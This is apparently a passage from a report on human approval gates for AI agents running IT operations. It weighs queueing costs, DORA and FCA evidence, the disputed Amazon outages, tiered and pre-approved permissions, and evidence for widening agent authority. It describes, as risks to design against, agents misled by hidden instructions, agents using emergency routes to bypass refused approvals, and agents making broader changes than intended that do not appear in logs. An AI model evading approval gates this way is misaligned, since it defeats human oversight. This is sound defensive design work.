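| 120 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

If 120 requests arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to review, 84 are still waiting at the end of the first day and 420 by the end of the week. To keep up, the organisation can add seven engineers, or its current three can spend only three minutes on each request.

Requests queue even when approvers have enough hours to review them all, because requests don't arrive evenly. If one approver is busy for a share *u* of the time and a review takes 10 minutes on average, a standard formula for random arrivals gives an average wait of 10 × *u*/(1 − *u*) minutes. That is 10 minutes for an approver who is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80% and more than three hours at 95%. Approvers therefore need a lot of spare time to answer quickly.

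Approvers who keep office hours are also at work for only 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a request made at a random time has a 76% chance of arriving when nobody is there. A request made at 17:00 on Friday waits 64 hours. Having an approver on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

When the engineers cut their reviews to three minutes, the record still lists an approver for every operation. After a failure, a manager can blame Lindqvist for missing a fault that nobody could have found in that time. The requester may also have checked the script less carefully because a colleague was going to sign it. GitLab, which sells software development tools, warns that a checkpoint nobody really exercises is worse than none because it creates false confidence. This warning is more convincing for approvals that are only meant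 to catch mistakes than for two-person approval, where it goes too far because even a careless second approver hinders a thief with one stolen account.

### Committees and colleagues

DORA, a Google Cloud programme, studies how organisations deliver software. For *State of DevOps 2019*, it asked technology workers whether significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest performance group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. More approvals were associated with slower processes and larger, less frequent releases, which were in turn associated with more failures.

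The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval committees than it looks. DORA grouped respondents by how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach production, how quickly they restore service and how many changes fail. Waiting for a committee lowers the scores for speed even if the committee's decisions are excellent. The finding about failed changes doesn't have this problem, but it relies on respondents' own estimates in a single survey. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, and they probably favoured fast releases more than the average IT department does. The direction of cause is also uncertain because, as DORA itself observes, organisations often add approvals after outages.

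*Implementing technology change*, by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analyses more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, before AI agents. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes caused an incident in 3.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for all changes. These figures don't show that the boards were useless, since major changes are harder and would perhaps have failed more often without them. A high approval rate can also mean that teams prepare well for a board they expect to be strict. The FCA found that firms with long-established governance had fewer problems, but so did firms with smaller and more frequent releases.

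DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each production change, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. *Streamlining change approval* explains that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. A board that meets weekly also delays the average request by three and a half days, while a colleague can answer the same morning. Lindqvist can review the disk clean-up if they know the web servers and how the application uses its temporary folder. A board is more useful for coordination, for example when it knows that another team is moving a database that evening.

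DORA's later reports cover AI but don't seem to repeat the 2019 comparison for changes made by agents. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 30% of respondents to a June and July 2025 survey had little or no trust in AI-generated code. The programme's lead summarises the result in *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) as higher throughput, often with lower stability. According to TechTarget, the results differed significantly from those of 2024, but DORA had changed its measure, so the trend is hard to interpret.

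A 2026 DORA report on the returns from AI deals with approval more directly. It warns, according to a summary in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster, and that developers need extra time to verify what the AI wrote. Opsera (2026), which sells software delivery automation, reports that AI-generated changes wait 4.6 times longer for review than human-written ones. If that holds for fleet operations, agents will add to the approval queue and their proposals will wait longest in it. But lower stability is also a reason to check changes more, so the later findings support faster review rather than no review.

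### The dispute over Amazon's outages in March 2026

According to The Decoder, Amazon responded to a series of outages by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted code change. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report based on an internal briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" in Amazon's retail business and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

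*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the retail site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and the later one no longer mentioned AI. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

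In a post, Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false and disputed the role they gave AI. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates the post to 11 March. Amazon acknowledged that one of the incidents involved an AI tool, saying an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

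The two accounts of AI's role are partly compatible, because an engineer who types a command on an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. Amazon's denial is consistent with the incident it describes, but not with a trend of such incidents. The accounts of the sign-off rule contradict each other. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never introduced, or the press may have read too much into "controlled friction", but nothing published settles this.

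A senior engineer might have caught the bad advice if they had known the wiki was out of date and had time to check. If eight engineers each make ten AI-assisted changes a day, a senior colleague who spends ten minutes on each change has more than 13 hours of reviewing to do every day. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who says people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, but requiring sign-off from senior engineers would do little to help if they stopped reviewing too.

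### When waiting is the greater danger

Attackers don't wait for approvals. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites the 2026 annual report of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which the average time-to-exploit, measured from a patch's release to the first attack on the flaw, has fallen to minus seven days. Attackers are therefore often using a flaw a week before its patch exists. A few flaws that were exploited for months before a patch could lower this average a lot, and it presumably excludes the many flaws that nobody exploits.

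The figure is a weaker argument for skipping approval of patches than it first appears. No patch exists during those seven days, so an approval that takes one day extends the exposure from seven days to eight. The extra day still matters, because a published patch helps more attackers find the flaw. Slow approval does more harm when it delays blocking access to the vulnerable program or isolating hosts that an intruder may have entered, because these are the only defenses available until the patch exists.

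Suppose a monitoring program flags a laptop at night. Isolating it by mistake would lose one employee two hours of work. If the alarm is real, waiting 20 minutes for an approver might give the intruder a 50% chance of reaching other machines, which would take 200 hours to clean up. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, the average loss is 100*p* hours from waiting and 2(1 − *p*) hours from isolating at once. Isolating at once is better whenever *p* is above about 2%, even if the approver would always decide correctly.

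For a server that processes payments, the harm from a mistaken isolation might be equivalent to 500 hours. With the other numbers unchanged, the program should act without approval only if it is at least 83% sure. Whether an action is safe to automate can therefore depend on the host.

Czarniak argues that AI tools can sort alarms and recommend a response, but that execution, including the isolation, should stay with "well-defined, pre-tested workflows" that follow fixed rules. A model's mistake could then isolate the wrong laptop, but it couldn't introduce a new command.

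### Ways to need fewer approvals

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because reviewers then have too little time for the dangerous ones. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a baseline in which agents read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and deletions, payments and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If three engineers receive 120 requests a day, of which 80 only read data and 30 fit a pattern that someone has approved in advance, they have ten left to review. At ten minutes each, these take 100 minutes in total, which the three can easily manage.

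The tiers work only if an agent can't lower a request's tier by persuasion. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to determine the final tier, since hidden instructions that mislead the agent could also mislead a language model that rates the agent's requests. The rules can also depend on circumstances, such as an unusual hour or a sudden burst of requests.

If no reviewer answers in time, AWS advises passing the request to someone else and, if that fails, usually blocking the operation. Blocking suits the clean-up but not the infected laptop, where doing nothing is more dangerous than acting.

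**Pre-approved scripts.** AWS calls a lasting approval for one type of operation a "persistent trust" grant, and points out that it moves human judgement to the moment of the grant. Each grant should cover a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and people should be able to audit and revoke it. A grant for "any restart" would effectively remove oversight from that whole class of operations. For a narrower grant, engineers could review a script that restarts a hung web service and let an agent run that version on 40 named services, on at most three hosts an hour and 12 a day. Without the daily limit, the agent could run it on up to 72 hosts a day.

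With emergency access, an engineer takes administrator rights without waiting for approval. The system immediately alerts colleagues, and one of them reviews the log the next working day. The review can't undo anything, but it discourages misuse and finds faults that are still spreading.

Emergency routes tend to attract ordinary work. Emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of all changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA links the high shares to old technology, though a slow normal process would also give people a reason to use the emergency route. Only 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for other changes. The FCA suggests that people may take more care in an emergency, or that an open incident may hide a new one. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. If there is a separate route, only a person should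 be able to declare an emergency, because otherwise an agent could use that route every time it was refused approval.

### Which operations need approval

Whether an operation needs approval depends mainly on whether someone can quickly undo its effects, how many hosts it can harm, and whether the organisation has run this version of the action before. In the following table, "few" means the number of hosts the staff could repair by hand in about an hour, perhaps five. "One approver" can be the engineer who gave the agent its task. "Second person" means two-person approval.

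| Effects | Few hosts, familiar action | Few hosts, new action | Many hosts, familiar action | Many hosts, new action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | No approval | No approval | No approval, limited rate | No approval, limited rate |
| Quick to undo | Approved in advance, with limits | One approver | One approver, canaries and waves | Second person, canaries and waves |
| Slow or impossible to undo | Second person | Second person | Second person, canaries and waves | Second person, canaries and waves, confirmation after wave 1 |

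To ensure that an operation changes nothing, the agent has to run it from an account without write permission, because a script that the agent describes as read-only may still make changes. Such an account prevents even a badly written script from changing files, but the script can still overload a server or expose data.

Five operations would fall into the table as follows:

| Operation | Effects | Hosts | Familiar? | Result |
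|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure free disk space | Changes nothing | 10,000 | Yes | No approval, limited rate |
| Isolate a laptop after an alarm | Quick to undo | 1 | Yes | Approved in advance, at most five an hour |
| Restart web servers with a script the agent wrote today | Quick to undo | 3 | No | One approver |
| Change firewall rules that revert unless confirmed | Quick to undo | 2,000 | No | Second person, canaries and waves |
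| Delete old temporary files | Impossible to undo | 2,000 | Yes | Second person, canaries and waves |

The clean-up still needs a second person's approval in its twelfth month because the files on the servers are new each time, even if the script is familiar by then.

An operation is "quick to undo" only if the harm it causes, as well as the setting it changes, can be reversed quickly. Reconnecting the payment server takes a minute, but the payments it missed may be lost, so isolating it belongs in the bottom row. The number of hosts likewise includes every host the operation can harm, so restarting three servers counts as large if 2,000 others depend on them.

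Organisations seem to differ on which operations need approval. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme* reports that 44% of organisations in a 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling incidents, require a person to be involved when AI fixes problems that directly affect customers. The others may let AI act alone or may not use it for such repairs.

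### Evidence for widening or withdrawing authority

An agent's place in the table can change as it builds up a record, but AWS and GitLab disagree about how far. AWS keeps people in charge of high-risk operations and treats lasting permission as an exception for routine work. GitLab expects agents to move further, from making suggestions to acting with approval, and then to acting alone within limits. Each step requires a success rate that the organisation has set beforehand. If an agent reaches that rate and its authority hasn't grown, GitLab wants the reason examined in regular reviews.

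Some critics would replace most approvals with supervision of outcomes. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, by a technology chief at the network company Extreme Networks, describes an agent that repairs a network at 2 a.m. and a person who checks a summary of its changes in the morning. At a second organisation, the agent makes three further changes that are broader than intended, and the reviewer misses them because they aren't in the log. The article argues that tight permissions and complete records make the difference. This approach is reasonable for network settings that someone can restore the next morning, but a morning review comes too late if the agent has wiped or leaked data.

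Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, survey 22 systems that use language models to help run online services, and ask what evidence exists for giving agents more authority. Fourteen of the systems advise people, six investigate but can't change anything, and two can make changes within narrow limits. Researchers tested one of the two in a user study and the other in interactive test environments. Neither has been tested in a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm, which Zhao and colleagues rank as the best evidence. An organisation that lets an agent act alone today therefore has to rely mostly on its own data.

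Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose thresholds for agents that release software. An agent may propose actions for approval after 30 recommendations with 85% accuracy, and may act within narrow limits after 50 actions with 90% human approval. It may act more freely after 100 deployments with 95% success and no policy violations. They report good results, but describe them as representative and partly simulated.

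Approval rates are poor evidence for deciding which operations can do without approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Almost any agent could pass a 90% threshold with reviewers like these. The organisation should instead count what happened after the operations, including host failures, files that had to be restored, and complaints.

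A hundred clean operations in a row are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If 1% of an agent's operations are harmful, it still has a 37% chance of completing 100 without harm. By the same calculation as for canary hosts, the organisation needs 299 clean operations in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. An agent that performs ten restarts a day could reach 299 in 30 days, but a monthly clean-up would take almost 25 years. Operations that can harm more hosts at once also need stronger evidence.

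An organisation could run the missing comparison itself for a low-risk action such as restarting a service. It could drop the approval requirement for agent restarts on a randomly chosen half of its services, keep it for the rest, and compare incidents and recovery times. If 1% of approved restarts cause an incident, detecting a rise to 2% takes about 2,300 restarts in each group, or about 15 months at ten restarts a day in total. Only organisations with many restarts would get an answer soon.

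Authority should shrink much faster than it grows, since withdrawing it by mistake only brings back the approval queue. A single attempt to get around the gate, or harm beyond the limits of the grant, is enough reason for the executor to require approval again until someone has investigated. A new version of the model should also start with less authority, because the record covers only the old version. The same applies when the agent gets new tools or the services it restarts change substantially. GitLab cautions against punishing an agent for asking for help more often, since this may show that it recognises cases it can't judge. If the agent lost authority for asking, its developers would have a reason to make it ask less.
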